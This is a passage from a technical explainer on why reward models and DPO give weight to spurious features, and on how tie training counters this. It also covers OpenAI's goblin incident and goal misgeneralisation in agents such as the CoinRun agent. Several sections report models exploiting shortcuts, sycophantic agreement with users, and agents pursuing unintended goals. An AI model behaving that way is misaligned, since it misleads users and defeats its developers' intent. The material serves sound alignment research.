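Suppose the annotators also add 0.1 to an answer's score when its standardised quality q exceeds its standardised length l, and subtract 0.1 when q is below l. A weighted sum cannot represent this effect exactly. Everything else stays as in the example, and the features are normally distributed. Even with unlimited data, least squares gives weights of about (2.78, −1.78). At (3, −3) the learned reward is 13.7, while the annotators' own rule gives 3.1. The effect depends on q − l, which rarely exceeds 0.1 in magnitude in the training data, so a weighted sum needs a steep slope in that direction to approximate it.

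Shen and colleagues prove a general limit on the error that can remain even with unlimited data. If the true relationship departs from a weighted sum by at most δ, the weights and the constant term together can be off by up to 2δ/γ + δ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Because the departure is divided by γ, which is 0.032 in the example, a departure of 0.1 can move the weights by as much as 3.2. Their simulations used ten features in pairs with a correlation of 0.9, and added a distortion along the direction in which the features varied least. The total absolute error of the least-squares weights was 3.24 with 500 cases and 3.17 with 10,000.

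Logistic regression can also fail in a way that least squares cannot. Comparisons are separable if some set of weights gives the preferred answer the higher reward in every pair. Doubling those weights then always reduces the loss. If the preferred answer in a pair leads by two points, doubling its lead to four cuts the loss on that pair from 0.13 to 0.018. No finite weights are best, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. The comparisons are guaranteed to be separable when the differences between answers are linearly independent, which is possible whenever there are no more comparisons than features.

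*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, makes them grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every preferred answer a lead of at least one point. Zhao compares this with ordinary regression on perfectly collinear features, which has infinitely many finite solutions. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, so if quality and length were identical in the training data, it would give each a weight of one half.

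The maximum-margin solution also tends to spread weight over correlated features. Suppose the preferred answer is always one unit better and either 1 or 0.9 units longer. Quality alone would order every pair correctly, but the maximum-margin weights are about 0.55 on quality and 0.50 on length, because using both features achieves the required margin with smaller weights. Both weights grow as training continues, roughly doubling between a thousand steps and a million. For a policy trained on this reward, this doubling has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference policy.

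DPO has a similar problem. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports an earlier observation that DPO can produce policies that always choose the same response, because it has no separately regularised reward model. The paper contrasts DPO with identity policy optimisation (IPO), whose squared loss, unlike the DPO loss on a finite dataset, discourages the policy's probability ratios from moving far from those of the reference policy.

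A bad weight can therefore have at least four causes, and more data of the same kind affects them differently.

| Cause | Typical result | With more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Large weights of opposite sign, different in every sample | The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n |
| A slightly wrong model | Large weights that are similar in every large sample | The error remains |
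| Separable comparisons | Weights that grow with training time | The growth stops once the data contain comparisons that no weights can fit |
| Regularisation | Small weights, shared among correlated features or placed on one of them | The error remains if the penalty per case stays the same |

These causes affect how precisely a method estimates the weights. A spurious feature can also receive a weight because it predicts the annotators' choices, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that DPO can reduce its loss by using such a feature.

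### Removing the correlation by reweighting

If correlation in the data causes the problem, developers can try to remove the correlation by counting some examples more than others. For instance, they could count short excellent answers much more than long excellent ones, choosing the amounts so that quality and length are uncorrelated in the weighted data.

Shen and colleagues do this without specifying which combinations are rare. They first make an artificial dataset by shuffling each feature separately, so that each feature keeps its distribution but loses its correlation with the others. They then train a classifier to distinguish artificial cases from real ones. Each real case gets a sample weight equal to the classifier's estimated odds that it is artificial, so cases with unusual combinations of features get large weights. Finally, they fit an ordinary regression with these sample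 weights.

To simplify, suppose quality and length each take only the values +1 and −1, and their correlation is again 0.999. They then disagree in one answer out of 2,000. To remove the correlation, each of those answers must count about 1,000 times and every other answer about half a time. A dataset of 10,000 answers contains about five disagreements, which carry half of the total weight after reweighting, so any noise in their scores goes almost directly into the learned reward. Reweighting leaves the variance of the learned weights unchanged, at about 500 times what uncorrelated data would give.

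Reweighting thus reduces the error from a wrong model but not the error from noise. In Shen and colleagues' error bound, reweighting shrinks the wrong-model term by increasing the smallest eigenvalue, but the noise term grows with the square root of the average squared sample weight. Their simulations are consistent with this. With 10,000 cases and a correlation of 0.9, reweighting reduced the error in the model's weights from 3.17 to 2.76, and the average prediction error over test sets with various correlations from 1.57 to 1.27. With 500 cases, the error in the model's weights rose from 3.24 to 3.42 and the prediction error hardly changed.

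They also trained price predictors on houses in King County, Washington, built between 1900 and 1919, and tested them on houses from six periods up to 2015. Reweighting made little difference for the two earliest periods but clearly reduced errors for the four later ones. On advertising data, where the features were less collinear, the improvement was modest.

Reweighting samples cannot supply a combination of feature values that never occurs, so the method's theoretical guarantee requires every combination to have some probability in the training distribution. A stable weight also may not measure what a feature contributes by itself because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, a regression coefficient describes an association. Measuring the direct effect of length would require either changing length while holding the other features fixed or making strong assumptions that preference data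 do not justify.

### Why prediction can look unaffected

Many statisticians regard collinearity as harmless for prediction, which is true for new cases from the training distribution. With two features, the error in the least-squares weights adds an average of 2σ²/n to the squared prediction error (0.02 in the example). This holds whatever the correlation, because the weights are least certain in the direction in which the data vary least.

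Tsao (2018), in *A group-based approach to the least squares regression for handling multicollinearity*, argues that the separate weights of strongly correlated features are unimportant as well as unmeasurable, since one feature is unlikely to change without the others. The important quantity is the features' joint effect, which the data determine very precisely.

Tsao illustrates this with a dataset of 13 cement samples, in which four ingredients predict the heat the cement gives off. The ingredients form two strongly correlated pairs. The regression explains 98% of the variance in heat, yet none of the four weights differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. For one pair, with signs set so that the two ingredients are positively correlated, raising both by half a unit increases the predicted heat by 0.72 (standard error 0.06). Raising one and lowering the other by half a unit changes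 it by 0.83 (standard error 0.75).

Tsao then predicts the heat for two mixtures outside the range of the data. The one further from the average mixture preserves the correlations, and its prediction has a variance of 5.3, or a standard deviation of 2.3 calories per gram. The one closer to the average breaks the correlations, and its prediction has a variance of 1,689, or a standard deviation of 41. In a separate simulation, ridge regression didn't solve the problem. At a point that broke the correlations, its mean squared error was 7.8, compared with 9.9 for least squares, and its predictions were too low by 1.0 on average.

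Whether collinearity is harmless therefore depends on whether the correlation persists. Fitting a model to cement data doesn't push future mixtures away from the usual proportions, but training a policy on a learned reward can push it towards answers that are long without being good. The table shows the effect in the example with ρ = 0.999. The last column assumes that a policy can reach any point within a distance of 3 from the average answer and picks the one with the highest learned reward.

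| Learned weights for quality and length | Score of a long excellent answer (3, 3) | Score of a short excellent answer (3, −3) | True reward of the policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights (1, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Least squares (3.24, −2.24) | 3.0 | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| Least squares (−1.24, 2.24) | 3.0 | −10.4 | −1.5 |
| Ridge (0.48, 0.47) | 2.9 | 0.03 | 2.1 |
| Lasso, keeping quality (0.9, 0) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
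| Lasso, keeping length (0, 0.9) | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.0 |

All the learned rewards score the familiar kind of answer almost correctly, but the choices they lead to range from the best possible to worse than average. The size of a scoring error also does not reliably predict how bad the resulting choice is. The weights (3.24, −2.24) overrate the short excellent answer by more than 13 points, but they still lead the policy to a good answer because they reward quality strongly. The other least-squares weights produce errors of the same size but lead the policy to a bad answer, because their weight on quality has the wrong sign.

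### What carries over to deep networks

The results apply most directly to the last layer of a reward model. Suppose the rest of the network is frozen, as it was for Banerjee and colleagues' ten heads. If the features barely vary in some direction across the training data, the weight in that direction has little effect on the loss, so training leaves it poorly determined. A policy that moves the features in that direction can then receive almost any reward.

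Extreme weights are less likely than the formulas suggest, because developers usually stop training long before it reaches the best fit. In the worked example, the least-squares weights are (3.24, −2.24). Gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting from zero with a step size of 0.5, gets the sum of the weights right almost immediately. But after 100 steps, the difference between the weights has moved only 5% of the way to its least-squares value, and the weights are about (0.63, 0.37). Short training therefore acts much like a ridge penalty, avoiding extreme weights and giving the spurious feature positive weight. If the weights start from random values, about 95% of the initial difference between them remains after 100 steps, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights even when the scores contain no noise.

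When developers train the whole network, the correlation between its features is no longer fixed by the data, so the variance formula no longer applies. A network's score can also level off or reverse far from the training data, whereas a weighted sum continues in a straight line. The figure of 16.4 at (3, −3) therefore illustrates how an error grows but does not predict the size of a real reward model's error.

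The theory of separable data has similar limits. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) treats logistic regression as the simplest neural network, a single neuron without an activation function, and uses the maximum-margin result to explain why it works well on new data. Such explanations apply to new data from the training distribution. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to a single layer of a deep network only in a restricted setting. They also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, can lead to a different solution on the same data.

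## Spurious features that keep their weight however much data is added

Sampling noise fades as data are added, but a spurious feature can keep weight for other reasons. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that this normally happens in DPO and reward modelling, and that spurious features would keep some weight even with unlimited comparisons from annotators who cared only about causal features. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the annotators' choices relate to true value.

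### DPO as logistic regression

Moya and colleagues study a log-linear policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Let θ be the change in these weights between the reference policy and the trained one, and let Δ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The DPO loss for one pair is then

−log σ(βθ·Δ),

which is logistic regression on feature differences. A linear reward model has the same loss with β = 1, so the results also apply to the first stage of RLHF.

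A pair's margin, βθ·Δ, is how much higher the implicit reward is for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Each pair influences training in proportion to 1 − σ(margin), which is one half for every pair at the start, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of μ, the average of Δ. If preferred answers are longer on average, for whatever reason, length gains weight on that first step, though later steps may remove it.

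To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues assume that margins stay small and replace σ(z) with 1/2 + z/4. The error of this approximation is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Setting the average gradient to zero gives

Σθ = (2/β)μ,

where Σ is the matrix of mean squares and mean products of the differences in Δ. This is also the least-squares solution for making θ·Δ equal to the constant 2/β on every pair. In other words, the approximate problem is to give every preferred answer the same lead.

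Assuming that margins are small at the end of training is a strong assumption, because it means that the features barely predict the annotators' choices. Suppose a single feature is one unit higher in the preferred answer in 90% of pairs and one unit lower in the rest. The formula gives a margin of 1.6, while the exact logistic solution gives 2.2. For larger margins, Moya and colleagues rescale the formula's answer by the average curvature of the loss, which corrects its size but leaves its direction unchanged.

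### Mean bias and leakage

With one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, the equation is easy to solve. Let a and b be the mean squares of the quality and length differences, c the mean of their product, and μ_q and μ_l the preferred answer's average leads in quality and length. Then

θ_length = (2/β) × (a μ_l − c μ_q)/(ab − c²).

Each term in the numerator is a way for length to gain weight. Moya and colleagues call the first mean spurious bias, which appears whenever preferred answers are longer or shorter on average than rejected ones, even if length and quality are unrelated. They call the second correlation leakage, which appears whenever length and quality are correlated, even if preferred and rejected answers have the same average length.

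The second term is negative when the features are positively correlated. Suppose a = b = 1, c = 0.8, β = 1 and μ_q = 0.1, but preferred and rejected answers have the same average length. The learned weights are then 0.56 for quality and −0.44 for length. Better answers in these data are usually longer, so we would expect preferred answers to be longer than rejected ones. Because they aren't, the fit gives length a negative weight.

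The main theorem states that if either μ_l or c is not zero, the weight on length is "generically" not zero. Moya and colleagues define the word as meaning outside a set of problem instances with measure zero. The formula shows which instances these are: the weight vanishes exactly when

μ_l = (c/a) μ_q,

so that preferred answers are longer by just as much as their higher quality would predict. If nature drew μ and Σ independently from a continuous distribution, an exact match would have probability zero. Annotators produce μ by choosing between the answers whose differences make up Σ, however, so μ and Σ are not independent.

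### When the two terms cancel

Suppose the annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model with weights θ†, which are zero for every spurious feature. Let D be the first answer's features minus the second's, with the answers listed in random order. The first answer wins with probability

σ(βθ†·D) ≈ 1/2 + (β/4) θ†·D.

The difference Δ equals D if the first answer wins and −D if it loses. For a given D, its average is D times the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, or about D × (β/2) θ†·D. Averaging over all pairs gives

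μ ≈ (β/2)Σθ†,

because D and −D contribute the same squares and products to Σ. Substituting this into Σθ = (2/β)μ leaves θ = θ†. The spurious weight is zero.

If the true weights in the example with c = 0.8 are 0.2 for quality and 0 for length, preferred answers lead by 0.10 in quality and 0.08 in length. Mean bias contributes +0.44 to the weight on length and leakage contributes −0.44, so the two cancel, although each is more than twice the true weight on quality in magnitude.

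The spurious weight is zero even without the small-margin approximation when a Bradley–Terry model of the causal features generates the choices, because logistic regression with unlimited data then recovers that model's weights exactly, whatever the size of the margins. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the small-margin formula gives zero spurious weight under a weaker condition. It needs only that the choices depend on the causal reward in a way that treats the two answers symmetrically.

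The theorem is therefore correct as stated, but its exceptional set contains the standard model of preference data. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the spurious features would not change anyone's preference, but this alone does not make the spurious weight non-zero. They also note that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry annotators; it needs only the averages μ and Σ.

A companion post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, lists stronger assumptions, including unlimited data and labels that never favour the worse answer. The assumption about labels excludes Bradley–Terry annotators, who sometimes choose the worse answer, but it also conflicts with small margins. If the true reward is a weighted sum and no label is wrong, the true weights order every pair correctly. The comparisons are then separable, so the fitted weights grow without limit,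 and the small-margin formula describes an early stage of training. Length's share of the weight in the long run depends on which pairs occur. If quality differences can be arbitrarily small in every combination with length, only the true direction orders all pairs correctly, and length's share tends to zero. If there is always a clear gap in quality, length can keep a large share indefinitely.

In one experiment, Moya and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry case by simulating annotators who used only the causal features, which were correlated with the spurious ones, and training on 10,000 pairs for 15,000 steps. The spurious weights rose above the predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above it at the end. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins growing beyond the range where the approximation holds. Slow convergence would produce much the same pattern. With their step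 size of 0.005 and β of 0.5, the weight in a direction where the differences have a mean square of 0.2 would still be 39% short of its optimum after 15,000 steps.

### What restores the weight

The table shows how departures from the ideal case change the example. All rows assume unlimited comparisons, β = 1 and annotators who give quality a weight of 0.2.

| Departure | Learned weight on quality | Learned weight on length |
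|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Annotators also give length a weight of 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The policy has only a noisy measure of quality, and half of the variance of its differences is noise | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Training stops when the weight on length is at its peak | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| The loss includes a penalty of 0.025 × the sum of squared weights | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Biased annotators are the simplest case, because DPO faithfully reproduces their taste for long answers.

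A missing or badly measured causal feature does more damage. An annotator may check whether an answer's facts are right, but the network's features capture this only partly. Length then helps predict the part of quality that those features miss, so the best predictor uses it. In the example, length gets more than twice the weight of the quality measure, although no annotator cared about length. This case probably matters most for language models, because a text's true value is much harder to compute than its surface properties.

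Early stopping leaves weight on length because the first gradient step raises the weights on quality and length in the ratio 0.10 to 0.08. Longer training slowly removes this error, whereas the error from a ridge penalty remains for as long as the penalty is applied.

Annotators can also be unbiased and still differ from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose they choose the better answer in 55% of pairs, whether it is better by one unit or by three, and each gap occurs in half of the pairs. For both gaps, the better answer is one unit longer in 90% of pairs and one unit shorter in 10%. The learned weights are then 0.059 for quality and 0.066 for length. A weighted sum that uses only quality predicts a stronger preference for the larger gap, but the annotators' preference is equally strong for both. Length differs by the same amount in every pair, so using it improves the fit.

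### The loss that more data cannot remove

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in deployment, where correlations may differ. Moya and colleagues score weights by the average log-probability they give to the preferences in Q. They then split the shortfall of a policy trained on n pairs from P into two parts:

shortfall = [best score possible on Q − score of the weights that unlimited data from P would give] + [score of those weights − score of the weights learned from n pairs].

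More data shrink the second part. With high probability it is at most a constant times a quantity Γ, plus a smaller term in Γ², where

Γ = 2β√(2(d + log(1/δ))/n) + B√λ.

Here d is the number of features, δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, B limits the size of the weights, and λ is the strength of a ridge penalty. Without the penalty, a hundred times as much data makes Γ ten times smaller.

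The first part does not depend on n. If the causal features keep the same average differences, moving the unlimited-data weights from P to Q changes their score by approximately

(β/2) θ_spurious · (μ_spurious in Q − μ_spurious in P).

With β = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on length, the score falls by about 0.5 if the preferred answer goes from being one unit longer than the other answer, on average, to one unit shorter. If the average difference in length stays the same, this term is zero, and the spurious weight does no harm to first order. The weight can still cause mistakes when the correlation disappears without reversing, because length then adds noise to every comparison.

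The split holds for any three sets of weights, so it does not show that the first part is positive. The first part is zero if the same Bradley–Terry annotators judge both distributions by causal features alone, because the best weights are then θ† in both. "Irreducible" means only that more pairs from P will not reduce this part. Its size depends on the departures in the table.

Moya and colleagues illustrated this effect in a simulation with linear models. They trained on up to 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.75 and then reversed the sign of the spurious features. Accuracy on the reversed data levelled off just below 50%. The cause is unclear, because the stated settings make the labels depend only on causal features through a logistic function, and the spurious weight should then vanish with enough data. The simulation may have generated the spurious features from the recorded choices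 instead of from quality. The spurious features would then contain information about the annotators' random errors that the causal features lack, and logistic regression would use it.

### A neural network and a hotel recommender

Moya and colleagues then trained a small neural network as a reward model. Each simulated answer had a hidden quality, ten noisy causal measures of it, ten spurious features and one additional shortcut. A fixed random network scrambled all of these, so the reward model never received them separately. The spurious features and the shortcut rose with quality in training but fell as quality rose in the adversarial test.

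Accuracy in the adversarial test stayed at about 25%, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features pointed to the better answer than on pairs where they pointed to the worse one.

Much of this happens because the causal measures are noisy. Each has noise with a standard deviation of 1, so even averaging all ten estimates quality only to within about 0.3. The shortcut has a multiplier of 6 and noise of 0.15, so it is accurate to within about 0.025. A network that predicts the labels as well as possible should therefore rely on the shortcut. The experiment is a strong demonstration of the missing-feature case, in which more data of the same kind only add evidence that the shortcut works.

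In the language-model experiment's synthetic task, a prompt describes a traveller's needs and two hotels, and the model recommends one. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determine a hotel's true value, and seven other attributes have no effect on it: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff, with a correlation of 0.99 between these attributes and true value.

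Moya and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, on 5,000 such comparisons. The model chose the better hotel in 92% of test pairs with the usual correlation, 74% with no correlation and 64% with the correlation reversed. A model that ignored the seven attributes would have had nearly the same accuracy in all three tests. Unlike the small network, Llama still did better than chance on the reversed pairs, so it must have learned something about price, distance or the other causal attributes.

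The experiment departs from the ideal case in several ways. The hotel with the higher true value always won, so the labels had no Bradley–Terry noise. Training made a single pass through the data. *Selective Tie Learning* also reports that in its version of the task, true value includes a fixed random term for each hotel. If the description does not reveal that term, spurious attributes with a correlation of 0.99 are the best evidence of it. The experiment shows that the problem occurs under these conditions together, but not how much each one contributes.

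### Training on ties

Tie training adds pairs of answers that have equal true value but differ in their spurious features. Developers either choose the "preferred" answer at random or include each pair twice, once in each order. The DPO loss function stays the same.

Random labels may look uninformative, but they penalise any systematic preference between the two answers. Let m be the margin of one answer over the other. With both orders included, the average loss is

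−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. Suppose the policy gives a longer answer a lead of m = 2 over an equally good shorter one. When the label favours the longer answer, the pair raises the margin with a strength of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12. When the label favours the shorter one, the pair lowers it with a strength of 0.88. Over many ties the margin shrinks, and since the answers differ only in spurious features, the weights on those features must shrink too. At zero the two effects balance and the pressure stops.

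In the small-margin equation, ties contribute nothing to μ, because their differences average to zero. They only increase the spurious part of Σ. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons, λ₀ the mean square of each spurious difference in those comparisons and σ² its mean square in the ties. If the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other, and under a further condition explained below, the size of the spurious weights falls at least to the fraction

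αλ₀/(αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

of what it was. With 30% ties and σ² five times λ₀, this is 0.32. Moya and colleagues found reductions close to the predicted ones in linear models.

The weights on causal features can also recover. In the table's example with a noisy measure of quality, 30% ties of this kind reduce the weight on length from 0.118 to 0.028 and raise the weight on the quality measure from 0.053 to 0.089. The model then fits the original data somewhat worse, because length did help to predict the choices in that data. If annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model and quality were fully measured, ties would change nothing, because the weight on length would already be zero.

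A single spurious feature always loses weight when exact ties vary it. With several spurious features, weight can move from one to another. If longer answers are also more formal, ties that vary only length may increase the weight on formality. A condition in Moya and colleagues' theorem excludes such badly designed ties. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty had the similar side effect of making a policy's answers more confident.

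In the neural-network experiment, a quarter of the training data consisted of ties, which reversed the spurious features but left the causal ones unchanged. With 32,000 training pairs, the ties raised adversarial accuracy from about 25% to about 70%. With little data, they made hardly any difference because sampling error still dominated.

For the hotel task, informative ties paired two hotels of nearly equal value, one with the best spurious attributes and one with the worst. Non-informative ties also paired hotels of nearly equal value, but their spurious attributes followed that value and so differed little. Two further runs mixed the two kinds. Ties made up 30% of the training data in every run that included them.

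| Training data | Usual correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, about 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, about 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

More than half of the improvement on reversed pairs, 12.7 of 22.5 points, came from adding ties with little spurious contrast. Moya and colleagues suggest that random labels on near-equal hotels act as a weak general regulariser. The runs with ties also had more training data. The companion post argues that this does not explain the result, because informative ties helped more than the same number of non-informative ones and the small network gained nothing from more ordinary comparisons. That supports an effect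 of spurious contrast, but a Llama run with extra ordinary comparisons would have been a more direct control.

In the last row, after training on informative ties, accuracy was higher with the correlation reversed than with no correlation. A small remaining spurious weight can explain this seemingly odd result. When the correlation is reversed, the spurious attributes subtract a roughly fixed share of the better hotel's lead, so it still scores higher if that share is small. With no correlation, the attributes vary randomly and sometimes favour the worse hotel strongly enough to outweigh a narrow lead.

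A separate series of runs varied the number of ties. Accuracy on reversed pairs rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half of the data. The first 10% of ties accounted for 11.4 points of that gain.

Natural ties may be less helpful. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened performance in translation and summarisation and kept the policy closer to the reference policy. They avoided the loss of performance by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that give ties their own probability. They measured task performance, not robustness to changed correlations, so their results do not contradict the hotel experiment.

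### Ties that only look equal

Developers can make ties by altering a known feature of an answer, such as its length, while preserving its content. If they do not know which feature is spurious, they can ask a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then have annotators check the result. They can also collect pairs that annotators call equally good. Because such pairs differ in many ways at once, they can reduce the weights on spurious features that nobody has identified. According to the companion post, this is the main advantage of ties over comparisons designed so that the better answer scores lower on a named feature. Too many of those comparisons can also push a weight below zero, whereas ties do not push it past zero.

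The causal features need not be exactly equal, but their differences must be small compared with those in the spurious features. In a linear simulation with small random differences in the causal features, ties still reduced the spurious weights roughly as predicted.

The method fails if annotators cannot recognise equal value. Suppose they rate two proofs as equally good because both look convincing, although one contains an error. Random labels on this pair then reduce the weight on correctness and leave the weight on appearance unchanged, the opposite of what the developers want. Ties from more careful annotators can reduce reliance on features that impress hasty ones, but they cannot correct an error that the careful annotators share. Moya and colleagues leave open how much inequality between tied items the method tolerates and how to construct good ties at scale.

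### Choosing which ties to use

A tie between answers that the policy already rewards equally has no effect on training, so *Selective Tie Learning* ranks candidate ties by how much each one should reduce spurious reliance. It first trains a model on ordinary comparisons alone. The more exact of its two rules then estimates how the optimum would move if one tie were added and the causal weights readjusted. This requires the gradient of each tie and the curvature of the loss. In linear models, the predicted and actual effects agreed in sign for 99.8% of ties. The rule also identified ties that increased spurious reliance.

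The rule that needs fewer resources selects the ties with the largest margins in either direction. If the spurious differences in the pool are normally distributed with the same correlations as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5.

On hotel pairs with the correlation reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties selected by margin and 74.6% with 500 selected at random. A second task used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, in which emojis usually marked the safe answer in training and the unsafe one in the test. Accuracy on this task was 68.4% with 500 ties selected by margin and 59.3% with 500 selected at random. The rule that needs less computation matched the exact rule on hotels and did better on emojis.

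The researchers constructed the pairs in these pools to be equal, by swapping a hotel's spurious attributes or deleting emojis. In a pool of human judgements, a large margin could also mean that the annotators were wrong and one answer is better, so selecting by margin would favour pairs wrongly labelled as ties.

### Length and agreement as shortcuts

Length and agreement with the user are well-known spurious features in language models. *Selective Tie Learning* cites earlier findings that reward models often favour longer answers that are no more helpful, and that models trained on human feedback still tend to agree with users' stated beliefs (sycophancy).

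Preferred answers are 7.5% longer on average in *PIKA*, but this does not establish that the fit gives length any weight. By the condition for cancellation, the weight depends on how this difference compares with the difference in length that the answers' higher quality would predict. The fit gives length a positive weight if preferred answers are longer than predicted and a negative weight if they are shorter.

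Biased annotators are a likely cause of the weight on agreement, since people may enjoy having their views confirmed. In that case the weight accurately reflects their choices, and ties could reduce it only if someone judged the answers on their merits. A usable tie would be two equally accurate answers about a matter of taste, one of which opens by praising the user's view. If the user is factually wrong, an answer that agrees is worse, so the pair is an ordinary comparison, not a tie.

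Two methods from 2025 resemble tie training. Robust reward model training (RRM) adds neutral pairs with soft labels, which give target probabilities instead of a definite winner. Moya and colleagues consider it complementary to their method, which doesn't need this change to the labels. The other method creates altered versions of answers to counteract length bias. Both methods keep many of the added pairs, so training takes more compute, which was one reason for selecting ties.

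### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a spurious feature from a reward to the company's released models, which began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit was more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The prompt might have explained part of the pattern, so OpenAI also examined the rewards used in training. It compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended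 to score outputs with these words higher.

Creature words fit the description of a spurious feature because they often accompany playful writing, but nobody wanted more of them for their own sake. In its account, OpenAI does not explain how it built the reward, so the extra score could have come from biased judgements, a poor measure of playfulness or something else.

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, which it says a feedback loop can strengthen. Reinforcement learning makes the words more common, some of the resulting outputs are used in later supervised training, and the next model learns the habit from them. A search of the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further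 investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of overused words.

More data produced in this way would not have weakened the association, because the models' own outputs contributed to it. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

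## Which feature a trained system pursues when several fit

Developers can calculate the spurious weights in a reward model or in a policy's implicit reward. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also comes to favour some features of its situation over others, but there is no formula for calculating these preferences. When two features always accompany reward in training, developers can find out which one the policy pursues only by observing it in a new situation that separates them.

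### Wrong goal, lost skill and wrong reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that goal misgeneralisation occurs in a new setting when a system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. A system is capable of a task if it can do the task well after only a little tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour fits a goal if it does the corresponding task well with no tuning. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

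In one example, an agent in a three-dimensional world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes every episode, but in training an expert bot visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. It scored worse than an incompetent agent that did nothing, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

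Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that goal misgeneralization differs from a failure caused by a wrong reward, because the agent scores poorly on a reward that is correct.

| Failure | Behaviour in the new setting | Score on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of competence | Aimless or stuck | Low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Skilful pursuit of an unintended goal | Low |
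| Wrong reward | Skilful pursuit of what the reward favours | High |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both a wrong reward and a misgeneralised goal. The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward. A better world model reduces failures of competence, but it also makes the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal if the learned reward is biased.

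Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test for distinguishing goal-directed behaviour from aimless behaviour. They calculate how probable a recorded path is if the policy pursues some reward, averaging over many possible rewards, and how probable it is if the policy follows some fixed rule without pursuing a reward. The test counts a path as goal misgeneralisation if its true reward is low but it is more probable under the goal-directed explanation. In a small grid world, one policy walked to the place where its target used to be. The log-probability of its path was −14.1 under the goal-directed explanation and −30 under the other. For a policy that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point, the figures were −72 and −69. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching the system's behaviour.

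### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

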